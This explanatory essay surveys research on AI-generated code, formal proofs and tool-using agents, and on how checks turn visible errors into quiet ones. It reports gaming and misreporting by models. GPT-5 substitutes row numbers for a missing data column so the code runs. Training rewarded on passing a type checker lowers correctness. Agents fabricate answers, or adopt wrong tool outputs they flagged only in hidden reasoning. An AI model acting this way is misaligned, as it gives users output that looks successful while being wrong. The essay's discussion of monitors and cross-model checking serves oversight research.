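A language model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one. The method adds a checker that determines whether the program could still be completed without a type error after adding that token. If it couldn't, the checker sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks again.

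In one example, CodeLlama 34B wrote `parseInt(num` and continued with `, 10`. The compiler would reject this because `parseInt`, which turns text into a whole number, needs text as input, and `num` is already a number. The checker tracks the type of `num` and searches for operations that turn a number into text. It finds `.toString()`, so it allows that continuation and blocks the comma.

Mündler and colleagues tested six open-weight models on two sets of short programming problems. They kept every program that compiled and regenerated the rest using the checker. Any additional correct program must therefore have originally failed to compile, so we can calculate how many of the newly compiling programs were correct. The counts below combine all six models and are derived from the paper's error counts and percentages.

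| Programs written from a description | Without the checker | With the checker | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not compile | 540 | 211 | −329 |
| Compile but fail a test | 2,005 | 2,219 | +214 |
| Pass all the tests | 3,575 | 3,690 | +115 |

Compile errors fell by 61%, but the share of correct programs rose only from 58.4% to 60.3%. Of the 329 programs saved from a compile error, 115 (35%) were correct and the other 214 compiled but failed a test. The stronger models had a larger share of correct programs among those saved. The paper reports 17 of 26 for Gemma 2 27B and 15 of 21 for Qwen2.5 32B, which agrees with the calculation. For the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, only about 15 of 99 were correct.

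The 65% is an upper limit on quiet failures, because the tables do not separate programs that crashed from those that returned a wrong answer. Some errors were almost certainly converted into quiet failures, though. The compiler had been catching all of these errors, so the break-even fraction is zero. Anyone who relies on the compiler alone would let more faulty programs through, but would also get 115 more working ones.

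Without the checker, a programmer would probably show the model the error message and ask for a repair, which also produces programs that compile but are wrong. Mündler and colleagues had each of the six models try to repair all 540 failed programs. Without the checker, 1,967 of the 3,240 attempts compiled, and about 52% of those passed the tests. With it, 2,636 compiled, and about 48% of those passed. The models therefore produced more correct repairs with the checker, but also more faulty ones that compiled.

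### Blocking code that was valid

The checker covers only part of TypeScript, which is why Mündler and colleagues applied it only to programs that had failed to compile. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) reports that applying it to every program usually made the code worse. On one benchmark, the share of Qwen2.5 32B's programs that were correct fell from 82.3% to 72.3%. Even the share that compiled fell, from 98.1% to 90.9%, partly because the model ran out of time or space.

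The checker would have blocked 982 of the 4,231 programs by Gemma 2 2B that compiled normally. One of them counts the even and odd palindromes (numbers that read the same backwards) up to a given number. It calls a function, isPalindrome, that it defines further down. TypeScript allows this, but the checker does not support it.

The model had already written "is" when the checker blocked the rest of a correct function call. The model then completed the name as isNaN, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The new program compiles and runs, but no whole number passes that test, so for an input of 3 it would count zero palindromes instead of one even and two odd.

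Complete rules worked better. In TOML, a simple format for configuration files, a checker that accepted the entire syntax raised Gemma 2 2B's share of exactly correct answers from 31% to 48%. But when the rules forbade an optional space before the equals sign, the share of correct answers from a much larger model, Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B, fell from 62.5% to 1.9%. Most of its attempts hit the time limit, which made these failures easy to detect.

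### The missing data column

An error message is sometimes a program's most useful output. Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that builds risk models for lenders, described a small test of such a case in IEEE Spectrum in January 2026. A short Python program read a table and tried to add 1 to every value in a column that did not exist. Twiss gave the resulting error message to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked them to fix the code without commentary.

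No change to the code could supply the missing data. GPT-4 usually explained that the column was missing or added code that would report the problem. In all ten runs, GPT-5 used the row numbers instead. The program then ran without an error and filled the new column with 1, 2, 3 and so on, values unrelated to the data the user wanted.

This is the simplest form of conversion, but ten runs per model on one task can't show that newer models are generally worse. Twiss also chose the task and scored the answers. The instruction to return only code discouraged the best response, which was to explain the problem. Without that instruction, the model might have included a warning with the code.

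Twiss suspected that companies were training models on whether users accepted their code, which would reward code that runs. The much larger study by Biagiola and colleagues tested what happens when training rewards passing a check, though it did not compare old and new models. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B a reward of 1 if its program passed the type checker and 0 if it did not, regardless of what the program did.

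Afterwards, 97.9% of the model's programs compiled even with the checker off, up from 91.8%, but the share of correct programs fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. Programs that compiled but failed a test therefore rose from 56% to 65% of all programs. Biagiola and colleagues attribute the drop in correctness to the reward. For Qwen2.5 32B, which already compiled 98.1% of the time, correctness hardly changed. The result makes Twiss's explanation plausible for a weak model with a crude reward, but companies can also reward a model for passing tests.

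### Proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker is much stricter than a compiler. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the user writes a statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel verifies every step. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and make the model try again.

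Automatic checking allows people to trust proofs that nobody could read. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its model Claude proved the theorem in Lean in 11 days, using 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem's statement fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians can check that the Lean statement means the same thing.

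Other statements are harder to get right. As *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains, the kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the intended problem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) found a clear mismatch in a set of programming problems with formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do. One problem is to swap capital and small letters, so that "Cat" becomes "cAT". The specification required only that each output letter have the opposite case from the input letter. A program that turned "Cat" into "dOG" would satisfy it, and a proof that the program met the specification would pass the kernel.

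The audit calls this reading of the problem uncommon but defensible. It flagged bugs at least once in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, though an AI-based audit may include false alarms. Of the 80, 21 were based on a misreading of the whole problem. Another 48 were affected by peculiarities of Lean, such as the way it subtracts natural numbers. Natural numbers cannot be negative, so Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0. Suppose a bank specifies that a customer's balance minus a withdrawal must never fall below zero. If both amounts are natural numbers, every withdrawal meets this condition, even one of 500 from an account with 3, so the proof would not rule out overdrafts.

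An error that makes a formal statement false or too strong is easier to notice than one that makes it too weak, because no proof will pass, whereas a weakened statement is easier to prove. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found both kinds of error in a widely used benchmark. Sixteen problems had no solution as written, and a model that proved an oversimplified version of a problem still received full credit. Even the impossible problems could go unnoticed for a while, since a failed attempt may only mean that the problem is hard.

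Sometimes a Lean translation is faithful to a source that is itself wrong. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of open problems, gives Erdős Problem 728 as an example of a source text with a mathematical error or an obviously unintended meaning. A proof checker cannot correct such a mistake because it has no record of what the mathematician meant to ask.

### The proofs for 123 software libraries

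Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. These tests mostly find obvious failures, such as crashes, because nobody has worked out the right answer for each input.

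Claude turned these tests into formal specifications and proved that the programs would exit normally on any input within a set size. That rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions, which are checks that programmers add to stop the code if something is wrong. Some memory errors can go unnoticed because the program overwrites neighbouring data and keeps running. While writing the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

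EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits of the proofs. They cover 239 entry points, so any function those tests don't reach remains unverified. They apply only to inputs under 64 MB and to a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. Because the proofs are about the compiled machine code, they do not automatically carry over to the same library compiled for a laptop with a different kind of processor. They also assume that the processor follows the model, which the miscalculating cores at Google did not always do.

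A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. An image library that swapped red and blue would satisfy a no-crash specification unless an assertion checked the colours. Claude went further for one piece of software, the Linux kernel's version of the compression method zlib, and proved that it follows the published standard. Such a proof can rule out wrong output because the standard defines the correct output.

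Richer specifications give people more to read. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. The kernel checks the proof, but people have to trust the 26,000 lines. That is about 1/250 the length of the proof, but much longer than the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line.

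Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, worries that people will examine specifications less closely as verified software becomes common. When verification took years, researchers staked their reputations on proving something worthwhile, and others reviewed and built on the results. Keles guesses that AI has increased the volume of verified software perhaps a thousandfold, which is too much for reviewers to examine in the same way. He wants every claim of verification to list what has been proved and what people still have to trust. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, also argue that the hard part is now choosing the specification and the model. They work for a company that sells verification, but the faulty specifications in the benchmarks support their argument.

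### Reducing loud and quiet failures together

A compiler checks whether the parts of a program fit together, so a program that calculates an average incorrectly can still compile. A test runs the program on an input with a known answer, and the program fails if it crashes or returns the wrong number. In the experiment by Mündler and colleagues, discarding every program that didn't compile would have removed 211 of the faulty programs that remained after the checker was applied. Discarding every program that failed a test would have removed those 211 and the other 2,219.

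The remaining errors are the ones the tests do not cover. Jackson (2026) cites a York University study of a benchmark in which models fix real software problems. The study found that 31% of the supposedly good patches had been accepted based on incomplete tests. A team that keeps asking a model for new versions until the tests pass will remove loud and quiet failures on the tested inputs, but may still accept a program that is wrong on every other input.

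A proof can close that gap, because it covers every input the specification allows. If the letter-swapping specification also required each letter to stay the same apart from its case, no program that crashed or returned "dOG" could satisfy it. The team can test whether the specification is strong enough by giving it wrong answers as well as right ones. It should accept "cAT" and reject "dOG". Similarly, trying a withdrawal of 500 from an account with 3 would quickly expose the bank's mistake.

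Someone still has to know the right answer to tell whether the tests are correct. If a model wrongly counts a missed exam as zero when calculating the class average, and writes both the program and its tests, the tests may expect the same low average that the program prints. A teacher would find the error by working out the average by hand for a small class that includes a student who missed the exam.

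## Language models that use tools

A language model with a code interpreter can write a short program, have the interpreter run it, and use the output in its answer. Other tools let a model read a file, query a database or book a flight. Tools prevent many mistakes in arithmetic and recall, but a model may use a tool's output in place of an argument, and the output may be wrong.

### Competition mathematics with and without code

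Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, tested seven models on competition mathematics problems with and without a code interpreter. They wanted problems for which Python would be useful but not sufficient on its own. GPT-5 put 1,679 of 3,472 candidates from four collections in this category, and the researchers tested the models on 1,000 of them. Two of the researchers labeled 40 problems themselves, and both agreed with GPT-5 on 76.2% of those it had put in this category, so some of the 1,679 probably don't belong there.

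The study used four measures:

- Accuracy is the share of problems with the right final answer.
- Win rate is how often GPT-5 preferred a solution written with the tool to the same model's solution without it, or the reverse, based on the errors in each.
- Miss rate is the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks.
- The step score comes from a process reward model, a model trained to judge whether each step of a solution is correct.

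The last three cover only solutions with the right final answer. Each cell in the table gives the figure without the tool, then the figure with it.

| Model | Accuracy | Win rate | Miss rate | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% → 28.7% | 58.6% / 41.4% | 45.7% → 49.9% | 93.0% → 88.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% → 71.9% | 56.0% / 44.0% | 38.8% → 43.8% | 57.5% → 50.2% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% → 64.4% | 49.0% / 50.9% | 45.5% → 47.6% | 73.6% → 67.9% |
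| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% → 40.5% | 41.3% / 58.6% | 50.9% → 52.8% | 77.9% → 57.8% |
| Average of all seven | 37.8% → 43.3% | 52.4% / 47.6% | 46.2% → 48.8% | 76.7% → 71.1% |

On average, the models got more answers right with the tool but wrote slightly worse solutions. More than four fifths of the accuracy gain came from o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. These were also the only two models whose solutions GPT-5 preferred when they had the tool, so the models that gained most from code don't clearly fit the pattern of worse reasoning.

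The reasoning measures also have weaknesses. GPT-5 had the most right answers but the lowest step score, and GPT-4.1-mini had the highest step score. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues cite research showing that such scorers handle long, complex solutions badly. GPT-5 was one of the models tested, and it also selected the problems, compared the solutions and counted the missing steps. If each version's miss rate and step score cover every problem it got right, the tool could also lower the averages just by helping the model get harder problems right.

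### Fewer arithmetic errors, more gaps in the argument

GPT-5 also labeled the kinds of error in each solution that reached the right answer. Arithmetic and algebra errors were less common with the tool, but logical errors, unproven assumptions and unsuitable strategies were more common for nearly all the models, and fewer solutions were free of errors.

One problem is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. The integers from 6 to 11 work, for example, because 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a script that tried all 15 pairings for a range of starting numbers. The script found the sets starting at 1, 2 and 6, which is the correct answer, and the model wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

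The solution lacks a reason why no larger set works, but a short argument provides one. If the smallest number is n, the two products add up to at least 2n² + 6n + 2, while the third product is at most n² + 9n + 20. The sum is therefore larger than the third product whenever n is more than 6, so only six starting numbers need checking, which a script can do.

The missing argument matters because a pattern can hold for every case a script checks and fail on the next one. The expression n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A script that stopped at 39 would seem to confirm that the expression always gives primes.

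Solutions with more tool calls generally fared worse against the same model's solution without the tool and tended to omit more reference steps. Models may call the tool more often on harder problems, which could explain part of this trend. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues ruled out the length and complexity of the code as an explanation, since neither correlated significantly with the miss rate.

The researchers also read 70 solutions themselves and found that 54.3% used code in place of reasoning. They had picked the ten most suspicious solutions from each model, so the share among all solutions is presumably much lower.

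### Removal, conversion or a different way of writing

Arithmetic errors are fairly easy to detect, because a reader can redo the sum and an answer key will catch most errors that affect the result. If the interpreter had removed only these errors, the gaps in logic would have stayed as common as before. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a model without tools played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model often miscalculated, and with four numbers instead of three it also made many more planning errors, which a calculator can't fix.

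In the mathematics study, selective removal can't be the whole explanation, because errors of logic and assumption increased. Whether this counts as conversion depends on what the reader needs. Suppose a model used to get a problem wrong because of a slip, and now gets it right by a search that proves nothing. The error is gone if the reader only needs the number. But a reader who needs a proof now has a gap in the reasoning, which can't be found by checking the answer key as the slip could.

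On problems that a model solves with or without the tool, the tool may change only how the model writes its solution. A model that has confirmed a result with code may leave out an argument it could have given. The written solution is then a worse proof, but the model may be just as good at mathematics. The study can't distinguish this from a loss of mathematical ability, because it compared finished solutions and did not trace individual errors.

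Checking against an answer key misses all of these gaps, because every solution in the comparison had the right answer. A step scorer can miss them too, because each step in a solution may be correct even though a crucial step is missing. Comparing a solution with a reference reveals missing steps, but it also penalizes valid proofs that use a different approach. A proof checker such as Lean would reject the search for consecutive integers, because checking a range of cases does not prove a statement about all cases.

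Many problems don't require a proof. For example, if the task is to find an arrangement that satisfies a list of rules, a program can check the arrangement, however the model found it. In *MathConstraint* (2026), which uses automatically generated combinatorial problems, a Python tool raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 66.9% to 80.9% and Claude 4.6 Sonnet's from 18.5% to 70.5%.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried to restore the reasoning while keeping the benefits of the tool. They retrained GPT-4.1 on pairs of solutions with the same results, where the preferred solution argued mathematically and the other relied on code output. GPT-5 preferred the retrained model's solutions to the original's 58.2% of the time, and the miss rate fell from 49.9% to 46.6%. Accuracy barely changed, from 27.0% to 27.6%. The step score fell from 85.9% to 83.3%, so the solutions became more complete, but their individual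 steps did not become more reliable. A one-sentence instruction to treat code results as hints also improved the win rate but reduced accuracy to 25.1%.

### Four kinds of tool failure

The interpreter in the mathematics study was assumed to work correctly. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested what AI agents do when a tool fails. The agents worked on 24 tasks in simulated environments that included a file system, a stock trading service and a car's controls. In each trial, the test software intercepted the agent's tool calls and caused one fault, after which the tools worked normally.

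There were four kinds of fault. A tool could time out, disappear, or reject a call as if someone had renamed one of its parameters, and each of these produced an error message. In the fourth, silent corruption, the tool gave no error message and returned a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing. The corruption affected only what the agent read, not the environment itself.

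Kraishan tested six models in three pairs, each with a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering) and a standard model from the same family. There were 1,920 trials, including some without a fault. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool. Another model, which wasn't told whether there had been a fault, read the tool call, the result and the agent's next message and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. On a sample of trials, its decisions matched a person's 86% of the time.

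| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents flagged 91.3% of the faults that came with an error message, and the rate was almost the same for all three kinds. They flagged far fewer of the corrupted values. Catching a corrupted value requires some knowledge of what the result should look like, for instance that a car can't hold more fuel than fits in its tank.

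In fault-free trials, agents complained about 26.8% of the results from successful calls, as the first row shows. The other figures should be compared with this rate, because an agent that complained about every result would flag 100% of the faults. If agents would have complained about 26.8% of the corrupted results anyway, they responded to the corruption itself in only about 44% of the remaining cases. Some of the complaints in fault-free trials may have been correct, since these environments also produce genuine problems, such as an account balance that is too low. When a call in a fault-free trial returned a genuine error, agents acknowledged it 90% of the time.

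The baseline also determines how useful a flag is. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 tool results are corrupted. At Kraishan's rates, the agent would flag about 6 of those 10 and about 265 of the 990 correct results. Someone who investigated every flag would find a corrupted value about once in every 46, and would probably soon stop looking.

### Wrong values that leave the final state unchanged

Kraishan measured recovery by whether the environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Silent corruption did not clearly lower this rate, and a missing tool was the only fault that lowered it by clearly more than chance.

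This is less reassuring than it seems, because the measure doesn't cover what the agent tells the user. An agent that reads a corrupted fuel level can give the driver the wrong figure while the state of the simulated car remains correct. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) reports a similar gap in tests with faults copied from real incidents. Corrupted values spread to later steps in roughly a fifth of the episodes where the researchers could track them, and about two thirds of those episodes still passed the task check.

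A low detection rate may also reflect the test rather than the agent. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and outcome even though only one agent saw information that contradicted the wrong value. An agent that asks for a share price and gets one that is 20% too high may have nothing to compare it with.

### Whether reasoning helps

In Kraishan's study, reasoning models flagged faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their standard counterparts. They were 10.4 points more likely to change their next action after a fault, but recovered about as often. The difference in flagging was clearest for the Qwen pair and could have been due to chance for the DeepSeek pair, so the three pairs tested are not enough to establish a general rule.

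Other experiments suggest that reasoning makes wrong final answers less likely. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents through 2,100 trials with faulty tools and compared their answers with the correct ones. They counted an answer as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact. When they stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before each action, fabricated answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of trials.

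The disagreement may be partly about what counts as noticing. Kraishan's method relies on what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counts as having missed it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found that agents often notice faults without mentioning them. They gave 14 models arithmetic problems and altered the numbers returned by a code interpreter. The models passed on the wrong result in 35.5% of all cases, and in 33.5% of cases where they could solve the problem without the tool.

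When two Qwen reasoning models gave the wrong number, they had mentioned the conflict in their reasoning in 88% and 96% of cases. In most of these cases, the reasoning also contained the correct value. Across the study's code and web search tests, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a wrong result included a warning to the user. A person who reads only the answer would therefore miss many errors that are visible in the reasoning, at least when developers make the full reasoning available.

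When Yang and colleagues presented the same wrong numbers to six of the models as information from the user instead of as tool output, the adoption rate fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. The two conditions differed in other ways, including whether the model had a tool available, but the models were clearly able to do the arithmetic.

### Shopping agents that start from the same error

In Kraishan's trials, each agent took its own steps before reaching the fault. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead started every agent from the same recorded history, taken from e-commerce processes such as recommending products and preparing livestreams. Each of the 167 cases had three versions, which showed the agent a correct value, a plausible wrong value or an obvious failure at one point in the history. The agent then continued on its own.

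Across ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, agents succeeded in 72% to 83% of cases with the correct value, 51% to 56% after an obvious failure and 28% to 40% after a silent error. They noticed 21% to 34% of the silent errors. That is well below Kraishan's 58.8%, but Zhang and colleagues counted an error as noticed only if the agent both identified a problem and acted on it.

In one case, a user had read an article about stocks, but the history recorded its category as "Pet" and "Cat". GLM-5.2 looked for other evidence and found videos about comedy and daily life. It took the lack of financial content as evidence that the user was interested in pets, and recommended canned cat food and litter boxes.

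Noticing an error was often not enough to fix it. In this benchmark, the agent could recover the correct information by calling the original tool again. Agents that noticed the error and did this succeeded 65.5% of the time, compared with 38.7% for those that noticed it but did not. In one failed case, Qwen3.6-35B recovered the correct start and end times of a livestream, then replaced them with a ten-minute window of its own and chose the wrong comment.

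The success rates come from a strict model judge. In a sample of 100 runs, most human raters considered 89 successful, while the judge accepted only 69. The same judge scored all three versions, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### When software hides an error message

The researchers inserted the faults in these studies, so the results show which faults agents miss but not how often such faults occur. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, argues that a silent failure can arise anywhere between the agent and the tool, including in the "wrapper" software that connects them. *Outcome Monitors* found a real example of this in recorded responses from public tools, where some responses marked as successful contained an error message.

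A wrapper that returns whatever data it has instead of an error can make an obvious failure hard to notice. Kaynar and colleagues tested this by changing only what the agent received when the tool failed. When the tool refused access, 60.5% of the agents' answers were correct and 16.0% were fabricated. When it returned part of the data with no warning, 42.0% were correct and 35.2% were fabricated. In one trial, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half the rows.

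Kraishan found that agents missed 8.7% of the faults with an error message and 41.2% of the corrupted values, and the first rate is 21% of the second. Suppose a wrapper fixes most tool errors but turns some into plausible wrong values. At these rates, if it turns more than about one error in five into a wrong value, agents will miss more faults than they did without the wrapper.

### Why a warning helped in one experiment and not in another

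The simplest remedy is to tell the agent that its tools may be wrong. This seemed to work well in 2024, when Sun, Min and colleagues gave five models simple equations with the output of a broken calculator in *Tools Fail*. When they warned the models that the tool could be wrong and asked them to verify its output, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 rose from 46% to 81% if it also explained its reasoning. GPT-4 rose from 86% to 89%.

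Kraishan added an instruction to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was as expected, but the instruction made no measurable difference. The test covered only one pair of Claude models, and later studies found mixed results.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues: broken calculator, GPT-3.5 | Correct answers | 46% | 81% |
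| Yang and colleagues: altered code output, six models | Wrong result adopted | 40.2% | 30.4% |
| Kaynar and colleagues: access denied, four agents | Fabricated answers | 15% | 6% |
| Kaynar and colleagues: partial data, four agents | Fabricated answers | 38% | 40% |
| Kraishan: silent corruption, two models | Fault flagged | 60.6% | 59.6% |

The instruction helped most when the model had a way to act on it. A model can check a calculator's result by doing the sum itself, and an agent that is refused access has evidence that it lacks the data. But an agent that receives half the rows of a table has no sign that there are more. Kraishan's alternative explanation is that the calculator experiment tested models on a single result, while agents have to spot the problem in the middle of a longer task.

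Warnings can also cause false alarms. When Sun and colleagues asked models only to accept or reject the calculator's output, the warnings led the smaller models to reject many correct results.

A more demanding instruction in the shopping benchmark also had limited benefits. Zhang and colleagues told three models to treat every tool result as potentially unreliable and to consider, as a separate step, whether it needed verification. All three noticed more errors and called the original tool again more often, but success rates rose only modestly for two of them and not at all for Claude Opus 4.8.

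### Checks outside the agent

A separate program can check an agent's answer against its tool results. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that searches the tool output for the answer's main figures and recalculates totals and averages. A stronger language model also checks for other problems, such as an agent answering a different question from the one asked. When the monitor flags a problem, the agent can revise its answer. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of trials, and fabricated ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

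The monitor was least useful for partial data, where fabricated answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A total calculated from half the rows agrees with the rows the agent received, so recalculating it doesn't show that rows are missing. The language model began to watch the agent's steps only after an error appeared, and partial data produces no error. The automatic checks in *Outcome Monitors* had a similar weakness. They flagged 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 that put wrong content in plausible text.

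Tool designers can make some of these faults easier to catch. If a database reported how many rows a complete answer should contain, a simple program could compare that number with the number the agent received and raise an error if any were missing. Calling the tool again would not catch the fault, because in Kaynar's tests the second call also returned incomplete data.

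## Larger models and using models to check models

Asking a language model the same question again can reveal that it was guessing, because the new answer will probably be different, but a model that learned something false in training will probably repeat it. Kaynar's agents had a similar problem with a faulty database. Calling it again did not help, because the second answer was missing the same rows as the first.

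Larger models make fewer wrong guesses, which removes many of the errors that repeating a question would have caught. Developers often use a second model to catch the remaining errors, but this works only if the second model doesn't make the same mistakes.

### Asking the same question several times

A language model chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much its answers vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this variation to detect errors. Their program asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. It then calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

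semantic entropy = − sum over groups of p × ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all agree, the entropy is 0. If five are Paris, three are Lyon and two are Marseille, the entropy is 1.03, and the user should distrust the answer.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as a ready-made safety gate for hospitals because it needs no retraining and works with different models. But Farquhar and colleagues designed it only for arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. If a model gives the same answer every time, the entropy is 0 whether the answer is right or wrong.

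Researchers usually rate such detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. A detector that scores below 0.5 tends to rate right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones.

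### Errors that a model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common repeated errors are. They recorded each model's answer with randomness switched off. If it was wrong, they switched randomness on and asked the same question 15 more times. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 answers meant the same as the original, and inconsistent if any of them differed.

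Nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), were tested on trivia and science questions. Inconsistent errors fell markedly as the models got larger, but self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly.

If the number of fixed mistakes stays level as models get larger, that looks like selective removal, in which the larger model loses the guesses and keeps the fixed mistakes. If the number rises, the cause could be conversion, in which the larger model settles on a wrong answer where the smaller one was guessing. The totals alone can't show which happened. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes a case that looks like conversion, although the cause was further training, not size. Llama3-8B and its instruction-trained version made the same error on a multiple-choice medical question. When the researchers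 shuffled the options, the original model's answer changed, but the instruction-trained model kept giving the same wrong one.

The boundary between the two kinds of error is also somewhat arbitrary. A model that gives a particular wrong answer 95% of the time has only a 46% chance of giving it 15 times in a row, so most such errors would count as inconsistent. At 99%, the chance is 86%, so some errors could become "self-consistent" simply because the model has become slightly more likely to make them.

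A model's consistency may be a better guide to the model overall than to any one of its answers. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that models which applied medical concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to known medical mistakes, after controlling for medical knowledge. Within a single model, though, consistency on a concept did not predict where it would make mistakes.

Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on equal numbers of the two kinds of error. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions.

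| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability the model gave to the words of its answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's own estimate that its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe combined with a probe of a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The drop in the first row is expected almost by definition, because the researchers selected these errors for not varying. The score is slightly below chance because some of the right answers did vary. The next three rows are more informative, since those detectors don't depend on repetition. A probe is a small program that learns to recognize errors from a model's internal activity, using answers already marked right or wrong. Even the probe did clearly worse on self-consistent errors, so these errors seem to resemble correct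 answers in the model's internal activity as well as in its output.

### Adding a second model

For the last row, a second model, Qwen2.5 14B, read the question and the first model's answer without having to write its own. Tan and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen's internal activity and combined the two probes' scores, which raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. When they trained and tested probes on the same set of questions, the gain ranged from 0.01 to 0.08 across four models and two question sets.

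Part of the gain may come from using a more capable model. When Qwen2.5 72B checked the answers of Qwen2.5 7B, the best combination gave no weight to the smaller model's probe. But a Llama model with 3 billion parameters also helped, raising the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, even though its probe alone did slightly worse than the original. A second model can therefore help even if it is no better than the first, as long as it is different enough.

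Tan and colleagues say this is because two models seldom share a self-consistent error. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated a wrong answer. That is encouraging for using one of these models to check the other, but it doesn't show that their errors are independent. If the Llama model made self-consistent errors on 5% of all questions, for example, 9.6% would be nearly twice the rate expected by chance.

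### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Two larger studies found that models' mistakes are substantially correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, where questions usually had more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies.

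Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so they will agree on most questions even if they have nothing in common. The measure subtracts this expected agreement and divides by the most that could remain:

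similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

With four options per question, the expected agreement is about 81.3%. If the models agree on 90% of questions, their similarity is 0.46. The full version of the measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Among 130 models, similarity rose with capability.

These results are compatible with the 9.6% because the percentages are calculated over different sets of questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, which leaves out every question where the second model would have corrected the first. Tan and colleagues started from all of one model's self-consistent errors and counted a match only if the other model consistently made the same error.

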